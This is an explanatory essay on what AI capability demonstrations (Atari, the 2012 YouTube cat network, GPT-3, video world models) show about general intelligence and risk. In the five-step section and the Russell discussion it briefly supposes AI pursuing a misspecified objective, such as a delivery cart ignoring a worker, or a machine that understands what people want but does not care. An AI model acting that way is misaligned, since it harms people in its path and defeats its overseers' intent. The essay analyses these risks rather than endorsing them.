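# From learning games and images to dangerous AI: what capability demonstrations show and why the step is disputed

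## The argument from a demonstration to a danger, step by step

A capability demonstration publicly shows that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something, and its makers or audience treat this as evidence of what else that system or its successors could do. In 1997, for example, a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Demonstrations have come faster since 2012. Programs have picked out cats in unlabelled video frames, learned Atari video games from the screen and the score, and beaten the best human players of Go. Some researchers saw these results as early signs of general intelligence, the ability of one system to learn and carry out the broad range of mental tasks that people can, and therefore as early signs of danger. Others thought this interpretation was a basic mistake.

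Both readings were in print by 2015. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, had already remarked that the Atari program "gave a lot of people pause", as repeated in Electronic Design's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots*. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he added that if a newborn baby did the same "you would think it was possessed". He thought two or three hard problems remained, and that once researchers solved them there might be no major obstacle to human-level AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, took the opposite view. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he wrote that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded". He thought people who held them were making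 category errors, much as if they had seen a more efficient car engine and concluded that warp drives would soon follow.

Brooks and Russell largely agreed about what the machines could do but disagreed about how much anyone could infer from that. Brooks called the new learning algorithms spectacularly better than those of three years earlier, and Russell readily listed things the Atari program could not do.

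### How the systems learn

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numerical connections, very loosely modelled on nerve cells. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of connections that multiply and add them. It then outputs numbers that programmers read as an answer, such as a 90% probability of "cat". Training means running data through the network, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting each connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate these adjustments, was already about thirty years old when Brooks wrote. For a long time it worked in practice only on networks with two or three layers, so engineers had to design the early stages of processing by hand. A "deep" network has many layers, and training sets the early ones too.

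Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the change in the score, and nobody has to tell the program which moves were good.

Self-supervised learning, which older papers often call unsupervised, also needs no human labels. The training procedure hides part of the data, such as the next word of a sentence or a patch of a picture, has the network predict it, and compares the prediction with what was hidden. Language models get most of their training this way.

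All these methods favor whatever improves a number, whether or not the designers intended it.

### Five steps from a score to a harm

In an invented case, a company trains a network on a small computer game in which a cart fetches parcels in a warehouse and earns one point per delivery. After a week, the program scores 95 points a round, while a practised human player scores 80. A newspaper then reports that machines able to seize control of the world's supply lines are coming. Getting from the program's score to the newspaper's claim takes five inferences.

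1. From a score to a real skill. The program may be able to find parcels wherever they lie. Or it may have settled on a fixed route that works only because the game always puts the parcels in the same places. That would be a shortcut: a cue that yields good scores in training but is not what the task is about, so that it fails when conditions change. Moving the parcels would settle the matter.
2. From that skill to altered or new tasks. Suppose the program copes with moved parcels. The company might then widen the aisles, repaint the parcels or add a second cart. A person who had learned the game would hardly notice the new paint. Whether the program notices is something only a test can show.
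3. From a method that works on many tasks to one system that does many tasks. The company runs the same training procedure on thirty other games and gets thirty strong players. It now has a general method, and it also has thirty separate networks, each of them useless at the other twenty-nine games.
4. From games to the open world. Even a single network that played all thirty games would have had the benefit of exact rules, a running score and millions of free retries. In a real warehouse the floor gets wet, the camera gets dirty and every crash costs money.
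5. From capability to harm. A program that runs a real warehouse well is useful. It becomes dangerous if somebody turns it to a bad end, or if its objective differs from what people want at a point where the difference matters. A cart whose only reward is deliveries per hour has no reason to slow down for a worker in the aisle. It also needs enough reach to do damage before anyone stops it.

A demonstration can be strong evidence for one of these inferences and no evidence for the next. For example, we can learn a lot about the training method from the thirty games, but nothing about wet floors. The doubts also compound. Someone who was 80% confident in each of the five inferences, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% confident in the whole chain, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

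That figure measures only how far the parcel game supports the headline by this one route. The headline might be true for reasons unrelated to parcels, so the figure is not an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Some dangers also don't require every inference. A network that can only steer an armed drone is not at all general, but it can still kill people. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier discusses nearly this case in *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He argues that the problem with cheap killer drones is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm send them out. Lanier meant this as a reason to worry less about AI and more about drones, but it also means that the final inference, from capability to harm, depends on what a system controls as well as on how clever it is.

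### Performance and competence

Brooks's objection starts with the words "think" and "intelligence", which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words because people pack many meanings into them. Brooks uses "performance" to mean doing well on a given task, and "competence" to mean the wider understanding we assume in a person who does well on it. That assumption is usually safe with people. Somebody who looks at a photograph and says "a baby with a stuffed toy" can also point to the baby, would not mistake a collage of baby parts for a baby, and has some idea where to hold a baby's bottle.

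The image-labelling networks of 2014 could produce the same caption with none of the rest. Brooks explained that such a network could estimate the probability that each pixel belonged to a baby, but could not apply the rule that pixels at opposite edges of the picture cannot belong to the same baby. It might respond to patches that looked like eyes and feet without relating their possible positions to each other. It would not help a robot pick the baby up. His other example was chess. The programs that beat grandmasters searched enormous trees of possible moves, and the only explanation they could give for why one move was better than another was that it led to a part of the tree where the opponent had worse options. A beginner could learn from them only by playing against them. In his view, making such programs stronger brought them no closer to competence at chess.

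People overlook the gap partly because of vocabulary. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute revived a complaint that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics". If a programmer names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, people will think it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced. Mitchell found the same habit in the names of tests. When a program beat the human score on a "reading comprehension" dataset, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But many of these tests contained statistical regularities that let a program pick the right answers without the skill the test was named after.

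Brooks's distinction between performance and competence means we can't assume that a machine has all the other abilities a person with the same performance would have. This applies both to the step from score to skill and to the step from skill to new tasks. Machines could still acquire the missing abilities, and they have already acquired some of those he listed. Within a few years, networks that trace the outline of every object in a photograph were common. Brooks had allowed for this possibility, writing that work on spatial structure was under way and that nobody knew how hard it would be. He also conceded that the many researchers who once saw no future in backpropagation "were wrong". The gap between performance and competence therefore has to be measured again for each system, and the 2015 measurement is out of date.

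The distinction matters much less to the question of harm. By Brooks's own account, the machine that beat Kasparov did not know it was playing chess, so a machine can defeat a person without understanding what it is doing. Brooks had addressed this point the year before. Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) lists what a malevolent AI would need: intentions, a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could out-manipulate people, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them. This is a good argument against moving directly from games to the open world, because conquest plausibly requires most of these things and chess requires none.

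The word "malevolent" is a weak point, however. Russell told Quanta Magazine that he worried about a machine that is extremely good at pursuing an objective that "isn't quite right", which requires no malice. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on risks from advanced AI, made a similar complaint. It praised Brooks for dispelling myths about the state of the art but objected that he scarcely engaged with the ideas of Russell or the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This objection seems right. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is about what would follow if machines far more capable than people existed, while Brooks was writing about the machines of 2014, so both could be correct. But if the argument for danger does not depend on what the Atari program could do, then the program is not much evidence for it. At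 most, the program bears on how soon the question becomes urgent.

Mitchell addressed Bostrom's argument directly. She doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to see that nobody wants the whole Earth turned into paperclips, Bostrom's best-known example. She argued that human reasoning is bound up with emotions, culture and a sense of self, and that nothing in psychology suggests it could exist without them. An online response, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, accepted that a dangerous machine would need a fairly accurate model of the world but denied that it would also have to adopt human values. The review has the stronger argument here, since plenty of people understand what others want and do something else. Mitchell's point counts against scenarios in which a brilliant machine misunderstands a simple request, but not against those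 in which it understands the request and has no reason to care.

### The first-step fallacy

The other general objection is older, dating from the 1960s, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for a habit he saw among AI researchers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the field for half a century, took the term up again in 2012. As Mitchell quotes him, the fallacy is to believe that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI from the start, and therefore to count even the most trivial improvement in a program as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarises a talk by Mitchell, describes the mistake more simply as assuming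 that progress in one domain is ultimately progress towards general ability.

Mitchell collected claims that called the chess computer Deep Blue and IBM's question-answering system Watson a "first step", and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, a "step toward general intelligence". Rebecca Jacobson, reporting for the American broadcaster PBS, quoted DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis calling the Atari program "a first baby step" towards smart, general-purpose machines. Some admirers went further and described the program as general intelligence already, as in the title of Robohub's *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games* (2014).

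The fallacy involves two mistakes, which the monkey example does not clearly separate. The first is to assume that the climb leads toward the moon. The tree may not be on the way at all, and calling the climb a first step assumes that there is a last one. The second is to overestimate how much of the distance the climb covers, which may be almost none even if the direction is right. Lanier's version concerns distance. In it, someone who does not know the terrain says "I'm accelerating" and absurdly concludes that they are about to arrive.

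The history of AI suggests that the warning about distance is the sounder half. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning machine, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Eleven years later Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little perceptrons could do, and by the mid-1970s funding for the field had collapsed. The episode looks like a clear case of the fallacy, but Mitchell also describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's deep networks. The newspaper was wrong about the timing by more than half a century, but roughly right about which machine to watch. A continuum can exist even if most announced first steps lead elsewhere and the real ones look silly for decades.

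Sceptics have also made specific predictions that turned out to be wrong. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played it. In 2014 Russell answered Brooks's talk of centuries with an older example. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of power from the atom as moonshine, and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is limited evidence, because Russell chose it for its outcome and people rarely retell the cases where something called impossible stayed impossible. It does show that if no one knows how far off general intelligence is, the claim that it is centuries away is no better founded than the claim that it will arrive soon.

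A more substantial reply is that some particular results look like real steps, mainly those from language models. Given a few worked examples of a new task in its input, GPT-3 could often do the next one with no change to its connections. Researchers call this few-shot learning. It supports the third inference in the chain better than the thirty warehouse-style games did, because one network did many tasks, including some that nobody had trained it for specifically. That makes GPT-3 different in kind from Deep Blue, which could only play chess. But the result did not show that GPT-3 had the skills its test scores suggested, or that it could act reliably in the world, and Mitchell's warning about shortcuts applied to it in full.

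*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* offers a second reply, that even narrow methods generalise a little. DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, its Go program, to MuZero, which learned several board games and Atari games, because much of the underlying technique carried over. The review agrees that the first-step fallacy is real, and suggests that it arises because researchers fit their methods so closely to the task that a result seems to contain more insight than it does. It then estimates chess at 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 at 1%, using a heuristic that it calls dumb. These figures are guesses, but the more serious problem is that they assume general intelligence is a quantity of which a system can have 1%.

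### Intelligence without a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, in which AI advances along a single scale from narrow skill through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Because there are a great many of both, and no natural way to count or weigh them, any single figure for a system's general intelligence depends on choices that others could reasonably make differently.

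Whether a machine ranks above a person overall can depend on how much weight each ability gets, and the scores alone don't determine the right weights. Suppose a machine scores 9 out of 10 on abstract puzzles and 2 on making sense of everyday scenes, while a person scores 5 and 8. The person is ahead by 6.5 to 5.5 if the two abilities count equally, but the machine is ahead by 7.6 to 5.6 if the puzzles get 80% of the weight.

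From this they conclude that enthusiasts should not infer broad humanlike ability from success on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, and that sceptics should not infer its absence from a bizarre failure. Their main example of the second error concerns adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network mislabel them. One well-known paper took these as proof that image classifiers were a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with no grasp of the underlying concepts. Later experiments suggested that the networks were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the networks have blind spots where humans have none, and add that humans have their own, though nobody treats optical illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

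This partly weakens both of the older objections. Brooks's collage of baby parts shows that a network does not see as people do, but it does not by itself show how capable the network is. And without a single line leading to general intelligence, it is unclear what it means for a demonstration to lie on the continuum toward it. That is a problem both for people who call a demonstration a first step and for anyone who wants to say exactly how far away general intelligence is.

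The argument has limits, though. Odd failures may not disprove general ability, but they do refute specific claims, such as that a skill survives a change of lighting, and those are the claims that matter when someone wants to put the system in a car. Some comparisons are also possible without a single scale. If the machine scored 9 and 2 and its successor scores 10 and 3, the successor is ahead however the scores are weighted. Successive AI systems can often be ranked this way even where a machine and a person cannot. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on "alien" machine minds, similarly notes that a radically non-human intelligence can still be compared with people along particular dimensions, including planning and scientific ability. How closely abilities rise together from one system to the next is an empirical question that the philosophy does not settle.

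The non-linear view is not reassuring either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant" systems that are far above human ability in some respects and well below it in others. She warns that people might be caught off guard if they expect a machine that acts just like us to arrive before any superintelligence. A system could be superhuman at the few things that make it dangerous and still miscount the letters in a word.

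## The network that found cats in unlabelled YouTube frames

In June 2012 a team from Google and Stanford University reported that a neural network had learned to respond to pictures of cats without being told which pictures contained one. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled pictures alone. Newspapers described the work more broadly, as a computer that had taught itself what a cat is.

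The team used unlabelled pictures partly because labelling them takes a lot of human work. It was also interested in an idea from neuroscience, the "grandmother neuron", a brain cell that responds to one kind of thing, such as faces, or even to one person. If training on unlabelled pictures could produce such a unit in a network, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them.

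Earlier attempts had mostly produced detectors for edges and blobs. Le and colleagues suspected this was partly because training was so slow that researchers used smaller images and networks, so they made everything bigger.

### Nine layers and a billion connections

The training data came from 10 million YouTube videos. The team took one frame from each, so the network trained only on still images. Each frame was in color and measured 200 by 200 pixels, when 32 by 32 was typical for this kind of work. To estimate how common faces were, the team ran an ordinary face detector on 100,000 patches cut from the frames, and it detected faces in fewer than 3% of them.

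The network was an autoencoder, which turns its input into an internal code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. It needs no labels because each picture serves as its own right answer. This one had three stages of three layers each:

- The filtering layer computes weighted sums of small regions, 18 by 18 pixels in the first stage. Training sets the weights.
- The pooling layer combines neighboring filters by squaring their outputs, adding them up and taking the square root. Its output changes little if a pattern shifts slightly and excites the filter next door instead.
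- The normalisation layer adjusts each value relative to its neighbors, so that local contrast counts for more than overall brightness.

The network had about a billion adjustable connections, or weights, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. One reason is that it had separate weights for every location in the picture, whereas most image networks reuse the same filters across the whole picture.

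During training, each stage adjusted its weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) )

Here xᵢ is the stage's input for picture i. The weights W₁ encode it and W₂ rebuild it. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the rebuilt input and the original. It keeps the network from throwing away information needed to rebuild the input.

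The second term is the sparsity penalty. Hⱼ lists the filters in pool j, so each square root is roughly the activity of one pool, and the sum adds these up across all pools. The constant ε keeps the square root smooth near zero. The penalty is lowest when only a few pools respond to a picture. If two filters each respond with strength 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 when they are in different pools, but √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41 when they share one. The pools are fixed in advance, so training reshapes the filters until those in the same pool tend to respond to the same pictures. The number λ, which the team set to 0.1, controls how much sparsity matters compared with accurate reconstruction.

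The formula doesn't refer to cats, faces or any other objects. If a cat detector appears, it is because detecting cats helps the network describe YouTube frames compactly.

Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The network was too big for a single machine, so the team split each copy across 169. They ran five copies at once, each on a fifth of the data. Each copy sent its corrections to a shared set of servers without waiting for the others.

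### How the team found a cat neuron

After training, the network's top layer had a great many neurons, and nothing indicated what each one responded to. To find a face neuron, Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed random objects. They ran the pictures through the network and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds, counting a picture as a face if the response was above the threshold, and kept the one that classified the most pictures correctly. They took the most accurate neuron as the face neuron. They repeated the procedure for cats and human bodies.

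The labels therefore played no part in training the neuron, but the team needed them afterwards to identify it. The team also chose the neuron and its threshold using the same pictures that produced the reported score, so the score is somewhat inflated.

The baselines show how much this matters. The simplest is to answer "no" every time, which is right for 64.8% of the pictures because that is the share without a face. A second applies the same selection procedure to the network before any training, when its weights are still random. A third uses simple filters: the team cut 100,000 random patches from the training pictures, compared each one with every test picture as if it were a template, and kept the best. Le and colleagues reported these accuracies:

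| | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best simple filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The best neuron in an untrained network is only about two percentage points more accurate than always answering "no", so the face result clearly depended on training and not just on picking the best neuron.

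The network did less than the headlines implied. Always answering "no" gets 35.2% of the pictures wrong. The face neuron got 18.3% wrong, about half as many, and the cat neuron got 25.2% wrong, a reduction of a little over a quarter. Faces were also fairly easy to detect, since a template cut from a random video frame achieved more than half of the face neuron's improvement over always answering "no". Cats were harder to detect with templates, which makes the cat neuron more interesting despite its lower score.

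Two further checks support the claim that the network had learned something about faces. First, the team deleted every training picture in which the ordinary face detector found a face, then trained the network again. The best neuron's accuracy on faces fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best simple filter. So the face neuron came from seeing faces, not from a generally good set of filters. Second, the team enlarged, shifted and rotated faces and found that the neuron kept responding across a range of changes. This is evidence that the neuron can detect faces under altered conditions, but the team tested scaling and shifting on only ten faces, and rotation on only ten sequences of turning heads.

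The widely circulated image of a ghostly cat face came from a separate procedure. The team adjusted an image's pixels step by step, holding its overall strength constant, to find the input that made the cat neuron respond most strongly. The resulting image looks like a cat and shows what that one neuron responds to most, but the researchers had already identified the neuron using labelled images of cats.

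### Where the ImageNet gain came from

The paper's other main result concerned ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that people had sorted into categories. Le and colleagues took a network already trained without labels on both YouTube frames and ImageNet pictures, added a classifier on top, and then adjusted the whole system using labelled ImageNet photographs. This procedure is called unsupervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

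On the version with about 22,000 categories, the system named the right category 15.8% of the time. Random guessing would be right less than 0.005% of the time, and the best earlier result was 9.3%. The paper reported the gain over that earlier result as a 70% relative improvement.

The team also trained the same network from random weights, using only the labelled photographs. It reached 13.6%. The total gain of 6.5 percentage points therefore splits into two parts:

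- 13.6 − 9.3 = 4.3 points came from the large network and its labelled training.
- 15.8 − 13.6 = 2.2 points came from the unlabelled pretraining.

About a third of the gain (2.2 / 6.5 ≈ 34%) came from learning without labels. The pretraining images included ImageNet's own photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that third came from the YouTube frames.

On the older version of ImageNet, with about 10,000 categories and 9 million pictures, the earlier best score was 16.7%. The network scored 16.1% without pretraining and 19.2% with it, so here the whole improvement depended on unlabelled learning. Together, the two comparisons suggest that pretraining added two or three percentage points, and that its share of the improvement depends heavily on which earlier result is used for comparison.

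Google's announcement did not make this distinction. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) reported the 70% improvement and wrote that the team had achieved it by using vast amounts of unlabelled data to augment a limited set of labelled data. But the control experiment in the paper, which they both co-authored, indicates that most of that particular gain came from something other than the unlabelled data.

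### "It basically invented the concept of a cat"

The announcement and press coverage of the network contained small inaccuracies that all made the result look larger. The announcement compared the network to a very small "newborn brain" that had watched YouTube for a week, but it had processed still frames for three days. The *New York Times* report, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), opened with a secretive laboratory working on a simulation of the human brain. Its headline counted processor cores as computers, as did Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*. Markoff also wrote that the network had roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier efforts at recognising objects, when the accuracy was 1.7 times as high.

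Jeff Dean, one of the researchers, made the more consequential claim when he told Markoff, "It basically invented the concept of a cat." Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, said much the same that year at the Singularity Summit, a conference about machines overtaking people. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (Bishop, 2020) reports that he told the audience the system "has invented these concepts" just by observing the world.

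Andrew Ng, who led the project with Dean, was much more careful. He called the comparison between the network's parameters and the brain's synapses "a loose and frankly awful analogy". According to the paper, the human visual cortex has about a million times as many neurons and synapses as the network. David Bader, a computing specialist at Georgia Tech, treated that gap as a hardware problem and told Markoff that a model on the scale of the full visual cortex might be within reach before the end of the decade. Ng said it would be fantastic if scaling up current algorithms were enough, but his gut feeling was that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet".

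### Brooks on "catness"

Rodney Brooks discussed the cat result in a 2014 essay on Robohub, which argued that AI was a tool and not a threat. He accepted that deep learning may find a category of things in videos that correlates with cats. But he denied that this helps much with knowing what "catness" is, how it differs from "dogness", or that the two are much more like each other than like "salamanderness". He added that such a machine has no goals, cannot explain how it knows something, and cannot work out what would follow if that knowledge were false.

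The 2012 experiment does not resolve Brooks's doubt on the first point. Le and colleagues drew the non-cat pictures at random from ImageNet, so the test did not specifically measure whether the neuron could tell cats from dogs. A neuron that responded to any furry face with pointed ears might have scored about as well. "Correlates with cats" is a fair description of 74.8% accuracy against random objects.

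His point about salamanders is weaker, because image networks do learn similarities between categories. Evidence of this was already in print when he wrote. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports the five labels its network rated most likely for a photograph of a leopard, and the only plausible alternatives were other kinds of cat. Pictures of dogs in quite different poses also produced similar activity near the top of the network, although their pixels had little in common. That network learned from labels, so these results don't apply directly to the YouTube network, but they do show that a network can place cats nearer to some animals than to others without anyone programming the relation in.

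The rest of Brooks's list holds for both networks. Neither has goals, and neither can explain itself or reason about what would be true if cats were different. This is again the gap between performance and competence, and the cat network falls far short of what Brooks thought a malevolent AI would need. It also took no actions, so it offers little evidence for or against the danger of AI.

Bishop goes further than Brooks and argues that no computer program can understand anything. As evidence, he cites adversarial examples, which are subtly altered images that networks mislabel, and he concludes that the Google network neither proved that grandmother cells exist nor understood its pictures. His conclusion about this network is reasonable, but the altered images are evidence about how reliable networks are. They can't show that understanding is impossible for every program, which he argues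 separately on philosophical grounds.

### What later tests did to the neuron

Some of those altered images came from a test of the YouTube network itself, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues called "QuocNet" after its first author, Quoc Le, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They kept its learned features and trained a simple classifier on top to say whether a picture showed a car. They then took photographs that the classifier recognised correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce the wrong answer. The altered photographs looked the same to a person, but the classifier no longer recognised the cars. This worked on every picture they tried, with this network and all the others in their study.

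Random noise had much less effect. Szegedy and colleagues added so much of it to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and one network still classified about half correctly. Much smaller alterations, chosen to fool that network, reduced its accuracy to zero. The evidence on whether the skill survives altered conditions is therefore mixed. The face neuron kept responding to faces under the ordinary changes of size and angle that the original team tried, but a classifier using the same network's features failed under changes designed to fool it. Someone might use such changes against a security camera, even if they never arise in a photo-sorting program.

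The same paper raised a doubt about what a "cat neuron" is. Researchers usually interpret a neuron by collecting the pictures that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In a digit network and an image network trained on labels, Szegedy and colleagues did this for single neurons and for random mixtures of many neurons. The mixtures produced sets of pictures that looked just as related. If that holds more widely, the information about cats is spread across the whole layer rather than stored in a single neuron that lines up with them. Szegedy and colleagues did not report this test for the YouTube network, and the original team did not compare its best neurons with random mixtures.

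It is also unclear whether a network needs such neurons. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) describes experiments that switched off units in image networks one at a time. Removing the units that responded most selectively to one category did no more damage than removing unselective ones. But *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), in its review of earlier work, reports that removing many units cumulatively suggested that selectivity does help, and that removing them singly may mislead because another unit can do the same job. It adds that switching off a unit in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Le and colleagues had shown that the cat neuron's responses correlated with cats, but not that the network relied on it.

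Part of the original claim still holds. Training without labels can produce units that respond to faces, bodies and cats well above chance, and at least for faces, that response persists under some changes of view. These results partly support the first two steps, from score to skill and from that skill to altered conditions. The claim that the network "invented the concept of a cat" goes well beyond this evidence.

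### Labels take the lead

Ng's doubt about the algorithm looked well founded within months. The network that Krizhevsky and colleagues presented in December 2012 learned entirely from labelled photographs. It had 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with a billion in the YouTube network, and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. Their entry in that year's ImageNet contest averaged the predictions of several such networks. The contest used 1,000 categories and allowed five guesses per picture. Their entry missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

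Both projects also reported results on the older ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, which allows a more direct comparison. Le and colleagues had reached 19.2% with pretraining. Krizhevsky and colleagues reached 32.6% with a version of their network that had one extra layer. The teams split the photographs into training and test sets differently, but both found that this has little effect on the scores, too little to explain a gap of 13 points.

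The unlabelled data helped comparatively little, even though a label carries very little information. Choosing one of 22,000 categories conveys at most log₂(22,000) ≈ 14.4 bits, while a single YouTube frame in the 2012 experiment consisted of 120,000 numbers. But the test measures only whether the network predicts the right label. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) explain in *Deep Learning for AI* that pretraining may extract structure that has nothing to do with the categories. Pretraining is most useful when labelled examples are scarce, and ImageNet had made them plentiful. Pretraining had also made deep networks easier to train, but a simpler kind of artificial neuron, the rectified linear unit, soon removed much of that advantage.

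Computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two, and for some years training on labelled data led the field. But Krizhevsky and colleagues expected unsupervised pretraining to help their own network, and hoped eventually to use video, where movement gives clues that still pictures lack.

Learning without labels came back first in language, where a network predicting a missing word can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Video is harder because a scene can continue in countless slightly different ways. In 2021 Bengio, LeCun and Hinton described how to represent those continuations properly as still essentially an unsolved problem. Later models have trained on moving video, whereas the 2012 network trained only on still frames.

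## What models learn from unlabelled video now

The newer networks train on video, in some cases more than a million hours. Some predict an abstract code for the hidden parts of a clip, while others generate the video itself. Researchers call these networks world models when they predict how a scene will change.

The makers of these models also describe them as steps towards general intelligence. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) calls the model the "next step" towards advanced machine intelligence. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind describing simulating the world as "a crucial aspect of building AGI".

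### Predicting a code instead of pixels

A network that has to predict every pixel spends much of its capacity on details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, avoid this by having the network predict a code for the missing part of the video. The code can leave out the leaves and keep the path of a moving ball. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, and training works like this:

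1. The training program cuts a clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. An encoder network turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which are the code.
3. A predictor network receives this code and the positions of the hidden blocks, and estimates the code for those blocks.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the code that the predictor should have produced.

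Training makes the following error as small as possible over the hidden blocks:

‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the whole clip, E is the encoder, Ē is the second copy of the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the missing positions. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the predicted code is (0.2, 0.9) and the target is (0.5, 0.8), the error is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

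The network could reduce this error to zero without learning anything if the encoder turned every clip into the same numbers. The 2012 network could not fail in this way because it had to rebuild the picture. V-JEPA 2 avoids the problem by setting Ē's weights to a running average of the encoder's earlier weights and never adjusting them directly to reduce the error.

The main training set held 22 million videos and images, and the largest encoder had about a billion parameters. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues released a successor in March 2026. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, they found that the original codes contained little usable information about where things were in the picture, and suspected this was because training penalised errors only on the hidden blocks. They added a penalty for errors on the visible blocks, doubled the size of the largest model and used far more still images. The error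 of a simple depth estimator built on the codes fell by about half.

### Generating the video itself

Google's Veo 3, from 2025, produces an eight-second clip from a written instruction and an optional first frame. Video generators like it usually learn by diffusion. The training program adds random noise to real videos, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the instruction. Training rewards the network for producing video that resembles the training data, so accurate physics helps only as far as it affects that resemblance.

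Google's newer video model, Gemini Omni, builds on Veo and can also alter real footage. Google says the model understands gravity, kinetic energy and fluid dynamics, according to Android Authority's *Google's newest Gemini Omni model* (2026). In November, Nangia announced a version that generates 15-second clips (*Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026).

Interactive world models generate video that a user can steer. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a system that turns a text prompt into a scene that a person can move through at 24 frames per second. It produces one frame at a time, and The Decoder reports that each new frame depends on up to a minute of what came before, which is why a house can still be there when the user turns round. Genie 4, which followed in October 2026, adds sound and lets users change the weather or introduce a character while the scene runs. It can keep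 a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. DeepMind has used it to rehearse robot tasks in simulation and wants to train game-playing agents in such worlds, but details still drift in longer runs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*.

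### Surprise as a test of physics

Psychologists test what babies know about objects by showing them something impossible. In an example from Quanta Magazine (2025), a board hides a glass of water and then moves towards it. If the board seems to pass through the glass, many six-month-olds are surprised. Researchers usually judge surprise by how long the babies look.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this method to the first V-JEPA model. The network predicted the code for the next frames of a video. The researchers compared this prediction with the code for the actual frames and treated the size of the error as "surprise". Each test used two nearly identical videos, one possible and one impossible. The network passed if its error was larger on the impossible one, so guessing would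 be right half the time.

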